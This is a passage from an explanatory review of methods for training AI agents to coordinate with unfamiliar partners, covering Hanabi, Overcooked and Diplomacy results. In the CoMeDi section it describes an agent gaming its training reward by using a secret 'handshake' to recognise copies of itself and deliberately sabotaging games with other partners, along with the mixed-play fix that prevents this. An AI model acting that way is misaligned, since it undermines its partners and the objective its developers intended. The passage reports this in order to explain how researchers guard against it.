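The argument that people will learn an agent's conventions does not apply to someone who meets it only once. A caller to an automated helpline or a pedestrian in front of a self-driving car needs to be understood the first time. The argument also fails for people who cannot work out the agent's conventions or do not realise that they need to. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), people failed to build conventions with a language model and, in one experiment, could not reliably tell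 that their partner was an AI. Some of the Hanabi players gave up on their partner after a few games even though they knew it was a program.

It is also doubtful whether moving people to a new convention counts as cooperating with them. In Centola and colleagues' groups, everyone was matching before the bots arrived. Where the bots won, everyone was matching again afterwards, but the members had lost out from the mismatches in between. Switching made sense once the bots were there, since a member who kept the old name would fail to match with every bot. But bots that adopted the group's name would have produced the same agreement with almost no mismatches. The groups that held out did worse in one respect, because with 21% bots their members kept failing to match in about one meeting in five.

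Defenders of a fixed agent can reply that the result is a convention by Lewis's standards. If the choice is as arbitrary as a letter in a naming game, people lose little once they have switched. They would lose more by changing many real conventions, because they also use those conventions with people who never meet the agent. Suppose an office that writes the day first gets an AI assistant that always writes the month first, and the staff switch to match it. They will then misread the dates in their own old files, and colleagues in other offices will misread the dates they write.

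## The case for training agents on conventions people already share

The office could have avoided its trouble with dates by getting an assistant that wrote the day first, as the staff already did, so that nobody had to learn a new convention. On this view, a single way of acting does no harm if partners can expect it, and developers should worry more about which convention an agent learns than about how many it learns. In Cat and Dog, if Alice uses a code that Bob is likely to share, the chance of a match can rise above the 75% she needs, even though she is no more flexible.

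Researchers have tried three ways to choose good conventions for agents. They have removed arbitrary choices from training, so that a stranger could work out the agent's behaviour from the rules of the game. They have kept agents' play close to records of how people play. Most recently, they have given agents a written guide to their partners' conventions.

### Removing arbitrary choices

Other-Play, the training method behind one of the Hanabi agents that people found hard to read, makes a small change to self-play. The agent still practises with a copy of itself, but the copy may use different names for anything in the game that is interchangeable. Self-play looks for the plan with the highest

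score(plan, identical plan).

Other-Play looks for the plan with the highest

average of score(plan, relabelled plan),

where the average covers every relabelling that leaves the game unchanged.

In the game where two strangers try to pull the same one of ten levers, nine levers give a reward of 1 and are interchangeable, so relabelling them can turn "pull the third lever" into "pull the seventh". The tenth lever gives only 0.9, so relabelling can't swap it with any of the others.

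| Plan | Score with an identical copy | Score with a relabelled copy |
|---|---|---|
| Always pull the same 1-point lever | 1 | 0.11 |
| Pull a 1-point lever at random | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Pull the 0.9 lever | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Self-play picks the first plan and Other-Play picks the last. The 0.9 lever is also a good choice when the partner may reason differently. Let r be the chance the partner pulls it, and suppose the partner is otherwise equally likely to pull any of the other nine. Pulling the 0.9 lever then earns 0.9r on average, and pulling any other lever earns (1 − r)/9. The 0.9 lever is better whenever r is above 0.11, even if most partners never think of it.

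Hu and colleagues prove a more general result about two developers who separately train agents for a game whose parts have no names. If both use Other-Play, neither can do better by switching to another method, and no other stable pair of methods scores higher. But people can usually tell the parts of a game apart. With ten equal levers in a real room, two people might both choose the one by the door, while agents trained with Other-Play have no basis for choosing and score 0.1.

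In Hanabi, the interchangeable parts are the colours, which the method shuffles separately for each player. Training with shuffled colours raised the average score of twelve self-play agents, when paired with one another, from 2.52 points to 15.32. When the agents also learned to predict whether their own cards were playable, they averaged 17.65 without the shuffling and 22.07 with it. The agents still scored about 24 with copies of themselves.

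Shuffling breaks a code in which red means one thing and blue another, but it leaves some codes intact. One of the agents used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", which works just as well whatever the colours are called. The developer also has to specify what is interchangeable. That is easy for the colours in Hanabi, but Cui, Hu and colleagues point out in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) that finding a game's symmetries is computationally hard in general. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a way to learn them, including equivalences that go beyond renaming.

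### Looking where the partner looks

Sometimes several options are equally good and the rules don't favour any of them. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, base their solution on how people settle such cases. Two strangers who have to pick the same card can each look at one, notice where the other is looking, and agree on a card without speaking. They rely on a very general convention, that people tend to mean the thing they are looking at.

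The researchers' method, MATE, extends Other-Play with information about what a partner is attending to. An agent that works from images gives some parts of the picture more weight than others, and a map of these weights shows where it is "looking". Each agent receives its partner's map from the previous step. In training, it also gets a bonus for attending to objects that its partner will attend to next.

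In the test game, two agents have seven steps to point at any of five cards, and then each privately picks one. They score 1 if they pick the same card. Other-Play alone did no better than chance, which is 1 in 5. Agents trained with MATE scored 0.82 with partners from separate training runs. This score fell to chance when the researchers removed any one of the relabelling, the partner's map or the bonus for attending to objects.

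MATE also helped in two larger games, though less. In one OvercookedV2 kitchen it scored 132 in cross-play, compared with 117 for Other-Play. The agents' views overlapped for only about two thirds of that game, and the overlap was small. Training with MATE requires a program that picks out the relevant objects. Benintendi and colleagues tested MATE only with AI partners. A person can't send an agent a map of weights, so the agent would have to estimate one from something like the person's gaze.

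### Taking actions literally

Off-belief learning, the method that led Alice to remove the barrier, trains an agent to interpret its partner's past actions as if they were chosen at random, but to plan as if both players will play well from now on. A random player might point out a green card for no reason, so the agent learns from the hint only that the card is green.

In Cat and Dog, this gives Alice three options to compare:

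- If she sets the light, Bob treats the setting as random. A guess is worth 0 to him on average, so he quits and they earn 0.5.
- If she removes the barrier, Bob sees the animal and guesses correctly. They earn 10 − 5 = 5.
- If she ends the game, they earn 1.

The assumption about the future matters as much as the one about the past. An older method trains each agent to do as well as possible with a partner who acts at random throughout. Alice then ends the game for 1 point, because removing the barrier would lose 5 points and Bob would ignore what he sees.

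Hu and colleagues prove that, in games where players take turns, off-belief learning has only one solution for a given assumption about past play. Agents from separate runs should therefore learn the same strategy without training together. The proof fails when both players move at once, because there is no past action to interpret. In the game where two players each choose a or b, off-belief learning is the same as self-play and can settle on either letter.

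If an agent takes every hint literally, it misses what a sensible partner would mean. Hu and colleagues therefore repeat the training in levels. A level 2 agent interprets past actions as if a level 1 agent had taken them. Since level 1 agents tend to give useful hints, the level 2 agent can infer that a card its partner points out is worth attending to. Level 3 builds on level 2 in the same way, and so on. This does bring conventions back, but each level's conventions build on the level below instead of on accidents of a training run.

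The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi. The partner that signals with ranks is itself an Other-Play agent, and the last partner is a bot trained on human games.

| Agent | Separate run of the same method | Partner that signals with ranks | Partner that signals with colours | Human-trained bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
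| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

At level 1, a team can score nearly 21 out of 25 points in Hanabi with no conventions at all. Other-Play agents do well with their own kind but badly with the other two partners, because they all settled on using ranks to signal "play this card", a choice that the shuffling of colours had left open. Off-belief agents do better with the human-trained bot at every level. From level 2 to level 4, their scores also rise with the partner that signals with colours and fall slightly with the one that signals with ranks, so even conventions derived this carefully suit some partners better than others.

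### What people are taught

*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) compares the conventions of off-belief agents with those of people, using a measure from *The Convention Gap* (2026). Whenever someone plays a card, the literal hints and the cards in view determine the exact chance of a mistake. The convention gap is the rate of mistakes predicted from these chances minus the actual rate. If players make mistakes less often than predicted, they are probably getting extra information from conventions.

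The gap was 1.6 percentage points for level 1 agents, 21.7 for level 5 agents, and 26.2 for people in 425 games from an online Hanabi site. A larger gap does not mean better play, since the people averaged 18.5 points a game and the level 5 agents averaged 24.2.

When players played a card immediately after a partner's colour hint about it, the gap was nearly the same for people (41 points) and level 5 agents (40 points). When the hint had come earlier, the gap was 17 points for people and 6 for level 5 agents. Across the conventions that both groups used, people were not significantly closer to level 5 than to level 2.

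The difference was largest for hints that point to a card other than the one they touch. When people played a card just after a colour hint about a different card, their gap was 61 points, compared with 14 for level 5 agents. Such plays made up only 2.6% of the total. People on this site learn these conventions from the H-Group conventions, a system that a community of Hanabi players publishes and teaches, rather than working them out for themselves. An agent that reasons only from the rules can rediscover the ordinary use of a hint, but it has no particular reason to arrive at a convention that people had to be taught.

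### Staying close to human play

An agent can learn some conventions only from the people who follow them. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop. The car has to follow the rule human drivers follow, not one it developed with copies of itself.

The simplest way to learn human conventions is to imitate people, but programs that only imitate tend to play worse than the people they copy. Jacob and colleagues' method, piKL, starts from such an imitator and searches for better moves, subtracting a penalty for moving away from human play. This is the trade-off described earlier for Diplodocus, with λ setting the size of the penalty. If the other players' behaviour is held fixed, the best solution is

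new probability ∝ human probability × exp(expected score / λ).

The formula has the same form as the one for post-training a language model, with 1/λ in place of β. Suppose people choose a certain Diplomacy plan 10% of the time, and it earns two percentage points more of the final score than the usual plan. The agent chooses it 12% of the time with λ at 0.1, 45% of the time with λ at 0.01, and practically always with λ at 0.001. With a large λ, the agent gives up small gains that would require surprising its partners, but it can still take large ones.

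Adding search to a model that imitates human players can make it stronger without making it play less like a person. In chess, an imitator of players rated 1900 to 1999 correctly predicted 53.2% of such players' moves. With search, it predicted 54.3% and won more games. In Go, the imitator with some search settings won over 90% of games against the imitator alone, and predicted professionals' moves better. In Diplomacy, piKL predicted human moves as accurately as the imitator and was much stronger. A moderate amount of search seems to supply the planning that people do and imitators miss.

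Diplodocus extends this method to training. Bakhtin and colleagues designed it to model players as varying in how closely they follow human habits, with λ ranging from 0.0001 to 0.1. After the first turn, Diplodocus chooses its own moves with λ at 0.0001, which barely constrains it to play like a person. It predicts that other players will follow human conventions and chooses the best reply it can find. On Lewis's account, that is usually enough to make it follow those conventions too, because someone who expects others to follow a convention has a reason to do the same.

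The tournament with people included two versions of Diplodocus and another agent, BRBot, as well as DORA. Their scores, and their ranks among the 43 regular participants, were:

| Agent | Training | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play close to human play | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with some players modelled as less human-like | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Best reply to an imitator of people | 23% | 6 |
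| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% | 32 |

The margins of error were 3 or 4 points, so the tournament does not show that Diplodocus is better than BRBot or the best people. In games among AI agents, where the margin was 1 point, BRBot scored 18%, well below both versions of Diplodocus. Like Carroll and colleagues' best Overcooked agent, BRBot learned by practising with an imitator. Bakhtin and colleagues think such an agent learns to rely on blunders that the imitator makes but people mostly avoid.

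They also asked three expert players to judge the tournament games without knowing which agent was which. Asked which agent was strongest and which they would most like to cooperate with, all three named a version of Diplodocus both times. The panel was very small, but its answers suggest that a strong agent can also be one people want to work with.

The method needs records of human play, and the agent learns the conventions of the recorded players. Bakhtin and colleagues recruited their players from Diplomacy mailing lists and a Diplomacy website. Their results do not show how well the agent would play with people whose conventions differ from those in the records.

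### Putting the convention into words

A written guide can replace the records. Chirra and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with Level 1 of the H-Group conventions. Some of its rules are:

- A player who has to discard gives up the oldest card that no hint has touched.
- A hint that touches this card may be a warning to keep it, for example because it is a 5 or the last copy of a card the team needs.
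- Other hints tell the partner to play a particular card. If a hint touches several cards, the guide says which one it is about.
- Players should give hints only about cards that will be useful.

In one of the guide's examples, Alice points out the only 4 in Bob's hand, which is not the card he would discard next. The team has built red, green and blue up to 3, yellow up to 4, and purple up to 2. Taken literally, the hint means only that the card is a 4. Under the guide, it also means that Bob can play the card, so it must be red, green or blue.

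The players were programs written by coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running code. Each coding agent had two hours to write a program that would play well with unfamiliar partners. The agent could not test the program with those partners, so it relied on games between copies of the program and on any stand-in partners it wrote. The finished program played without help from the language model. In half of the conditions, the coding agent also received the guide and was told that its partners would follow it. Chirra and colleagues collected six programs from each model in each condition.

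They paired the programs with the Will-Hanabi bot, which members of the Hanabi community wrote to follow these conventions, and with two bots trained on records of human games. The average scores were:

| Program written by | Will-Hanabi bot, no guide | Will-Hanabi bot, guide | Human-trained bots, no guide | Human-trained bots, guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.42 | 18.54 | 15.53 | 16.92 |
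| Claude Opus 5 | 12.38 | 18.21 | 18.60 | 17.75 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.09 | 19.98 | 17.02 | 17.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 14.87 | 20.25 | 19.34 | 18.17 |

Off-belief learning at level 4 scored 19.70 with the human-trained bots but only 5.19 with the Will-Hanabi bot. Many of the games with the Will-Hanabi bot probably ended with the team losing all its lives, which scores zero here. Without the guide, Fable's programs scored nearly three times as high with that bot as off-belief learning did. With the guide, they came close to the 21.05 that the bot scores with a copy of itself.

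Part of Fable's lead without the guide may come from what the model had already learned. Chirra and colleagues tested four models on the H-Group rules, and the models earned between 83% and 89% of the points from memory. The models scored lower, between 42% and 75%, when applying the rules to particular situations. Having the text and a way to test their code may have helped them write a program that followed the rules they could recall.

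The guide also gave the programs the finesse, a move that needs at least three players and that players seldom find on their own. For example, Alice points out Cara's red 3 when the team still needs a red 2. Bob, who plays next, reasons that the hint makes sense only if he has the red 2, so he plays a card that nobody has told him about. Off-belief agents failed to learn this kind of hint, which gives information about a card it does not touch. When the chance arose, Astra's programs without the guide tried a finesse 0.35% of the time and never completed one. With the guide, they tried it 43% of the time and completed it 32% of the time.

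Weaker models could not make good use of the guide. When GPT-5.6 Luna's programs played with copies of themselves, they averaged 13.82 without the guide and 1.54 with it. Claude Sonnet 5's programs also did worse with copies of themselves when given the guide, although their score with the Will-Hanabi bot doubled. A badly implemented convention can be worse than none, because the program acts confidently on hints it has misread.

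### Combining the guide with practice

The programs followed the guide well but were not especially strong players. Even Fable's guided programs averaged only 21.81 when playing with copies of themselves, compared with over 24 for agents trained by self-play. Chirra and colleagues suggest that it is hard to write code that tracks everything a long game has revealed, whereas a neural network can learn to track it with enough practice.

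They therefore trained a network by self-play and penalised it for departing from the moves that a guided program would make:

training loss = self-play loss + 0.2 × (mismatch with the program's moves).

The approach resembles Diplodocus, except that the network's play stays close to that of a program written from a text, rather than that of an imitator trained on human games. The text determines which convention the network learns, and practice improves its play within that convention.

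The hybrid modelled on Astra's programs scored 24.28 with copies of itself and 21.97 with the Will-Hanabi bot. The one modelled on Fable's scored 24.31 and 21.69. Both hybrids did better with the Will-Hanabi bot than the bot does with itself, because they shared its conventions and were stronger players. An agent trained by the same kind of self-play, but without a program to follow, had scored 4.41 with that bot. The hybrids were narrowly trained, since they practised only with copies of themselves and learned a single set of conventions, but this did no harm when their partner shared those conventions.

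### When the partner does not follow the guide

The guide had no consistent effect when the models played with the human-trained bots. Fable's average fell from 19.34 to 18.17, which could be chance given how much the six programs varied. Opus's average also fell a little, while Sol's and Astra's rose. With the Will-Hanabi bot, the guide added between 5 and 11 points for all four models.

The coding agents with the guide had also been told to assume that every partner would follow it, so they had little reason to write programs that allowed for partners who did not. Some of Fable's loss may therefore come from that instruction rather than the guide. Chirra and colleagues did not test programs written for partners who might or might not follow the guide.

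Fable's figures give a rough idea of when the guide is worth using. Let q be the share of partners who play like the Will-Hanabi bot, and suppose the rest play like the human-trained bots. The guide gains 20.25 − 14.87 = 5.38 points with the first group and loses 19.34 − 18.17 = 1.17 with the second. It pays when

5.38q > 1.17(1 − q),

which means when q is above about 18%. The threshold is much lower than the 75% in Cat and Dog because a misunderstanding costs less. Fable's programs still followed the literal content of hints, which is true whatever the partner means by them. A convention that replaced the literal meaning would be riskier.

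The hybrids' results suggest that an agent can follow the guide and still do well with partners that don't follow it exactly. The hybrids scored 21.75 and 20.98 with the human-trained bots, more than any of the programs in the table. But Chirra and colleagues built no hybrid from a program written without the guide, so it is unclear how much the guide contributed. They also didn't test the hybrids with people, and they warn against treating the results as evidence of safe or effective cooperation with people outside these games.

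A larger limit is that most conventions have no written guide. Hanabi players wrote one because they often play with strangers and want the same hints to work with all of them. A short glossary might have helped the merged groups in Weber and Camerer's experiment, where each pair already had names for the same 16 photographs. But it could not have helped a tangram director meeting a newcomer, because the two had not yet agreed on anything to write down.

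## The case for training agents to adapt

Supporters of adaptive training point to meetings like the tangram director's, where partners differ or have not yet settled on a convention. No convention chosen in advance will suit all such partners, they argue, so an agent has to work out what its current partner is doing and join in. Carroll and colleagues thought their best Overcooked agent did well with people because it did this. Later researchers have tried to produce such agents on purpose, mostly by varying the agents' training partners.

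### Why varied partners reward flexibility

The game in which two players each choose a or b, and score a point when they match, shows how training can reward adapting. Suppose each pair plays ten rounds and sees the result of each round. Half of an agent's training partners always choose a, and the other half always choose b. If the agent always chooses a, it averages 5 points. If it guesses in the first round and then copies its partner's last choice, it averages 9.5. In self-play, two copies that always choose a already earn 10, so copying would gain them nothing.

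| Partner over ten rounds | Agent always chooses a | Agent copies the partner's last choice |
|---|---|---|
| Always a or always b, equally likely | 5 | 9.5 |
| Copies the agent's last choice | 9.5 | 5 |
| Alternates between a and b | 5 | 0.5 |

An agent that practised only with partners from the first row would learn to copy, and would do badly with partners from the other two. Two copiers that start with different letters swap letters for ever. With a partner that alternates, a copier is always one step behind and does worse than an agent that never adapts.

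### Partners who differ by chance

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, introduced Fictitious Co-Play, a simple way to get varied partners. They first trained 32 agents by self-play, each from a different random starting point so that the agents could settle on different conventions. They kept three versions of each agent: one from before training, one from when it reached half its final score, and one from the end. The early versions stand in for less skilled partners.

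They then freeze all 96 versions and train a new agent to get the highest

average of score(agent, partner),

where the average covers every partner in the pool. Because the partners are frozen, they cannot adjust to the new agent, and it has to adjust to them. If two cooks meet in a corridor, some of the partners will step left and others right, and an agent that always steps the same way will keep getting stuck.

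The researchers tested the method with 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games of Overcooked across five kitchens. The comparison agents had trained by self-play, in a group of 32 that practised together, or with an imitator of human play, as in Carroll and colleagues' trial. People delivered more soup with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with any other agent (p < 0.001 for each comparison), although it had learned nothing from human games. They also preferred it to every other agent, though only narrowly to the one trained with the imitator (p = 0.047).

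The new agent spent more time moving than the other agents in four of the five kitchens, which suggests it got stuck less often. It also divided its work between two pots about as evenly as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one. One participant said some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me".

A further test casts doubt on how much of this came from learning varied conventions. Strouse and colleagues trained another agent with only the finished version of each partner. The table gives average deliveries per game with three kinds of AI partner:

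| Test partner | Trained with all three versions | Trained with finished versions only |
|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

The fully trained partners came from 32 separate runs, so their conventions could easily have differed, yet the agent trained with them alone did less than half as well with the human proxy and also did worse with people. Much of the benefit seems to come from practising with partners who are slow, idle or mistaken. For example, people in the trial often stood still, which a fully trained partner seldom does. This fits Gessler and colleagues' finding that self-play agents struggle in these kitchens largely because strangers lead them into unfamiliar situations.

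### Searching for conventions that clash

Fictitious Co-Play relies on chance for variety, so several of its training runs may arrive at the same convention. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* describes CoMeDi, a method designed to find new conventions. It trains agents one after another and rewards each for working well with a copy of itself but badly with the earlier agents.

The researchers measure the difference between two conventions by how badly they clash. Counting how often two agents act differently would include harmless differences, such as two cooks taking different routes to the same pot without getting in each other's way. If one convention can replace the other without hurting the team's performance, a new partner gains nothing from the agent knowing both.

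In the game with a and b, suppose the first agent always chooses a. If a second agent also chooses a, it earns 1 with its copy and 1 with the first agent, so its reward after subtraction is 0. If it chooses b, it earns 1 with its copy and 0 with the first agent, so its reward is 1. Training therefore leads the second agent to choose b.

In longer games, an agent can exploit this reward by learning to tell whether its partner is a copy and sabotaging the game if it isn't. It might begin with a signal, which the researchers call a handshake, such as putting a plate in an odd place. A copy will pick the plate up. If nobody does, the agent stops working, so it scores very low with other agents even if it cooks the same way they do.

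They prevent this with what they call mixed-play. For the first part of a practice game, each player's moves come at random either from the usual self-play or from a game with an earlier agent. At a moment the agent cannot predict, the game switches to ordinary self-play, and from then on good teamwork earns a reward. An agent that has given up because nobody took its plate now loses points. Each new agent is trained to maximise

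score with a copy − α × score with the most compatible earlier agent + β × mixed-play score,

where α and β set the weight of the last two terms.

A small game shows the effect of β. Two players stand on a line with five positions and must move on every turn. They do well if they land on the same position, and they lose heavily if either steps off the line. The second agent found by the method behaved as follows:

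| β | Score with a copy | Score with the first agent | Games with the first agent in which a player left the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | −0.39 | 16% |
| 0.25 | 1.81 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0% |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.63 | 0% |

Without mixed-play, the agent sometimes steps off the line on purpose. With the mixed-play weight β at 0.5, it plays perfectly with a copy of itself and still uses a different convention from the first agent. With β at 1, it starts to repeat the first agent's convention, and the two play a perfect game together 24% of the time.

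For the trial with people, the researchers combined eight conventions into one agent, which practised with copies of itself while learning to imitate each of the eight. In a ring-shaped kitchen where cooks easily block each other, 25 people served an average of 3.68 dishes with this CoMeDi agent. They served 2.48 with an agent built the same way but without mixed-play, 2.24 with one whose training conventions merely used different actions, and 2.08 with a self-play agent. The average with an expert human partner was 3.25, slightly but significantly lower than with the CoMeDi agent (p = 0.045).

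The researchers then checked which conventions people had followed. They trained a program to recognise the eight conventions, and it could match a little under half of 5,000 situations to one of them with reasonable confidence. Half of those matched the first convention, the one plain self-play had found, which was also the most common convention for 20 of the 25 people. Yet the self-play agent had the lowest score of the four. Nobody followed any one convention throughout, and the self-play agent had not learned what to do when its partner departed from its own. This was probably its main weakness, rather than having learned the wrong convention.

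The combined agent recognises the kind of situation it is in and acts to suit the conventions that lead to it, but it does not learn about its partner during a game. The researchers suggest that later agents could use the history of play to adapt to a particular person.

### Learning from the partner's history

An agent that learns about each partner has to separate facts about the task, such as a pot needing three onions, from the partner's own habits, such as walking clockwise. Shih, Sawhney and colleagues built this separation into an agent in their 2021 paper, *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*. One part of the agent's network learns the task and is the same for all partners, and a separate part for each partner learns that partner's conventions.

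When the agent meets someone new, it keeps what it has learned about the task and learns only a new partner module. When a familiar partner takes up a new task, it can reuse that partner's module straight away. In tests on a simple choice game, a block-placing task and Hanabi, the agents adapted faster to new partners. The design resembles the model by Hawkins and colleagues, in which a person keeps separate beliefs about each partner. But the agent must retrain part of its network for every newcomer, which could take more games than a person is willing to play.

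*CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) avoids retraining by giving the agent a record of its recent games with the partner. It uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, because a transformer can change its behaviour in response to its input without changing its weights.

To make training data, they first create partners with hidden preferences. Each partner gets extra reward for certain events in the game, so one might be keen to fill pots and another to carry plates. For each partner, they also train an agent that works with it as well as possible. The transformer then sees a record of the two playing together, followed by a separate situation, and learns to predict what the well-matched agent would do there. Its training loss is

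−log P(the well-matched agent's action | the situation, the record of play).

The transformer has to infer from the record what sort of partner it has, because the situation does not come from the record and it cannot succeed by continuing a game it has just seen. The record is empty when the transformer meets a new partner. Each game is added after it is played, and once the record is full, the oldest game drops out. If the partner changes, the old partner's games therefore eventually disappear from the record.

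Wang and colleagues tested the method in Overcooked and in a football game with three attackers. With unseen AI partners, it did better than agents trained with varied partners, agents that retrained during play, and earlier methods built for quick adaptation. It also handled sudden changes of partner, and people found it more adaptive and reliable than the alternatives. The method suits repeated work with the same person, because it has no record of that person in the first game.

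### When the partner can adapt too

All these methods train an agent with partners that keep to their own conventions. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, point out that the agent then learns to always follow its partner's convention, even if the partner would have been willing to switch to a better one. They compare this to two people meeting who each speak several languages, some better than others. If I greet you in halting French and you answer in French out of politeness, we may never discover that we both speak fluent English.

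Their method has three stages. They first train agents by self-play, measure how well every pair plays together, and group agents that do well with the same partners, treating each group as a convention. Next, they train a second set of agents, each able to follow some of the conventions but not all. The final agent practises with both sets, so it meets some partners that can't change and others that can change only within limits. To do well, it has to try a better convention, see whether the partner follows, and return to the partner's own convention if the partner doesn't.

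A simple calculation shows when trying is worthwhile. Suppose a pair will play 20 rounds, the partner's current convention earns 6 a round, and a better one earns 10. Following the partner earns 120. Suppose instead that the agent uses the better convention for four rounds, earning nothing, and then either the partner switches or the agent gives up. The remaining 16 rounds earn 160 if the partner switches and 96 if not. If s is the chance that the partner will switch, trying is better when

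160s + 96(1 − s) > 120,

which means when s is above 37.5%.

Sriraman and colleagues tested the method in three games. In the first, players score by choosing the same action, over 20 rounds. In the second, they have to meet at one of six landmarks. In the third, they build an object together and must choose compatible sequences of tools. The table gives normalised scores for the versions in which every convention has a different value:

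| Game | Fictitious Co-Play, fixed partners | ConventionPlay, fixed partners | Fictitious Co-Play, adaptive partners | ConventionPlay, adaptive partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching actions | 37.4 | 36.6 | 24.0 | 52.6 |
| Meeting at a landmark | 56.5 | 60.6 | 53.7 | 66.1 |
| Building an object | 38.9 | 44.7 | 14.5 | 53.7 |

Across all the methods compared, the researchers estimated a gain of 10% to 50% with adaptive partners and a loss of up to 5% with fixed ones. The loss comes from trying conventions the partner can't follow. In the matching game, ConventionPlay took three to six rounds to settle on a fixed partner's convention, and most of the other methods took one to three.

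Fictitious Co-Play scores low in the building game partly because, much like the two copiers, each player waits for the other to commit to a plan, and neither does. An agent that leads breaks the deadlock. However, Fictitious Co-Play's results in this game varied enormously between training runs, so its average is only a rough guide. All the partners were programs that changed convention whenever their training made it worthwhile, whereas a person may be able to switch but not want to.

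### Programs that work out a code during play

In all these experiments, the agent learned by practising with many partners. In the OvercookedV2 kitchens, Chirra and colleagues instead used the same kind of coding agents that wrote their Hanabi programs. The researchers told each language model that its program would work with programs written separately, and that it should not assume those programs shared its strategy, roles or signals.

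The hardest kitchens for a newcomer are the two Test-Time Protocol kitchens, where the cooks must work out a code as they go. The table compares cross-play scores for programs written by four models with Gessler and colleagues' results for Fictitious Co-Play:

| Kitchen | Fictitious Co-Play | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook, simple | 1 | 174 | 197 | 191 | 196 |
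| Demo Cook, wide | 13 | 162 | 193 | 211 | 203 |
| Grounded Coordination, simple | 46 | 129 | 130 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | 6 | 133 | 130 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | 6 | 155 | 168 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | 23 | 202 | 120 | 177 | 218 |

Fictitious Co-Play worked well with people in the original kitchens but nearly fails here. Its agents scored only between 22 and 95 with copies of themselves, so a clash of conventions cannot fully explain the poor results. Perhaps every partner in the training pool had its own private signals, and the agents never learned to interpret so many. Two other methods that train with varied partners did no better overall.

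The code shows how some of the programs form a convention. In one of Astra's programs for the simple Test-Time Protocol kitchen, the cook who can see the recipe puts markers on a counter and watches which ingredient the other cook adds to the pot. The program assigns a probability to each way the other cook might be reading the markers. When the other cook adds an ingredient, the program multiplies the probability of each reading by 0.98 if the reading predicted that ingredient, by 0.02 if it predicted a different one, and by 0.35 if it predicted no response. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

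Suppose there are just two readings, which predict opposite ingredients and start out equally likely. After one response that fits the first reading, its probability is 0.98. Before the next update, the program mixes in some of its original uncertainty:

0.85 × 0.98 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.91.

If the cook's next response fits the second reading instead, the chance that the second reading is right rises to

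(0.09 × 0.98) / (0.09 × 0.98 + 0.91 × 0.02) = 0.83.

Without the mixing, it would have been only 0.5. The program can therefore follow a partner who changes code halfway through. If it gave every past response equal weight, it would adjust only slowly. The simulations by Hawkins and colleagues discount old exchanges for a similar reason.

The cook who can't see the recipe adjusts as well. If the markers change after cooking has begun and stay changed, Astra's program treats this as a correction, a sign that the wrong ingredient is in the pot. A program by Fable handles confusion more simply. It tries a new pattern of markers if the other cook does nothing for 20 steps or starts the wrong dish, and it changes the pattern at most four times in a game.

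Not all of the success comes from adapting. One of Fable's programs always marks the first recipe on the top counter, and one of Astra's starts with a code that follows the layout of the kitchen. Programs that start with the same natural guess may understand each other at once, as people do when one option stands out. This is useful with strangers who would make the same guess, but a partner who would guess differently is a harder test.

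The models' training data may also have included descriptions of these kitchens. Both Claude models that Chirra and colleagues quizzed could name all six. Astra could name none, yet its programs beat every earlier method in all of them. The researchers also designed two new kitchens, where Astra's programs scored 66 and 77, while agents trained by self-play scored 31 and 36 when paired with agents from other runs. Programs by different models also worked well together.

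This ability is recent and depends on the model. In the two Test-Time Protocol kitchens, programs by the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna scored 8 and 4 in cross-play, while those by Claude Sonnet 5 scored 57 and 73. Revising the program after trial games also helped. In every comparison, the final program was more compatible with others than the first one the model submitted for testing.

### Changing only the objective

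Chirra and colleagues also ran the same models with the same tools and time limit, but told each model to maximise "only the expected self-play episode return", which is the score of a team of copies. The researchers then selected the program with the highest such score. Under the original instructions, each model had chosen the program it expected to do best with strangers.

Stronger models wrote programs with a larger gap between self-play and cross-play when the goal was the best score with a copy, but their programs did better with outsiders when they were told to suit outsiders. Greater ability made the programs better at whatever the instructions rewarded, including the use of private codes, so a developer cannot assume that a more capable model will automatically be a better partner.

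The experiment changed both the wording of the instructions and the rule for choosing the final program, so it can't show the effect of the wording alone. It is still good evidence for the fourth view, because the models could write either kind of program and the aim determined which kind they wrote. It also suggests that a capable model can be adaptable without practicing with many partners, and that asking it to expect a stranger may be enough.

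### Training language models to form conventions

The coding agents wrote their programs before play began. A language model that talks with someone has to form conventions during the conversation, as the tangram players did. Two groups have trained models to do this.

In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025), Hua, Wang and Artzi searched human conversations for places where a speaker mentioned something again in a shorter form that the listener could still understand, then fine-tuned models to do the same. They tested the models in a repeated reference game that reliably leads people to shorten their descriptions, and on a second task in which the model had to complete a reference to something a document had already mentioned. The trained models formed conventions much better on both tasks.

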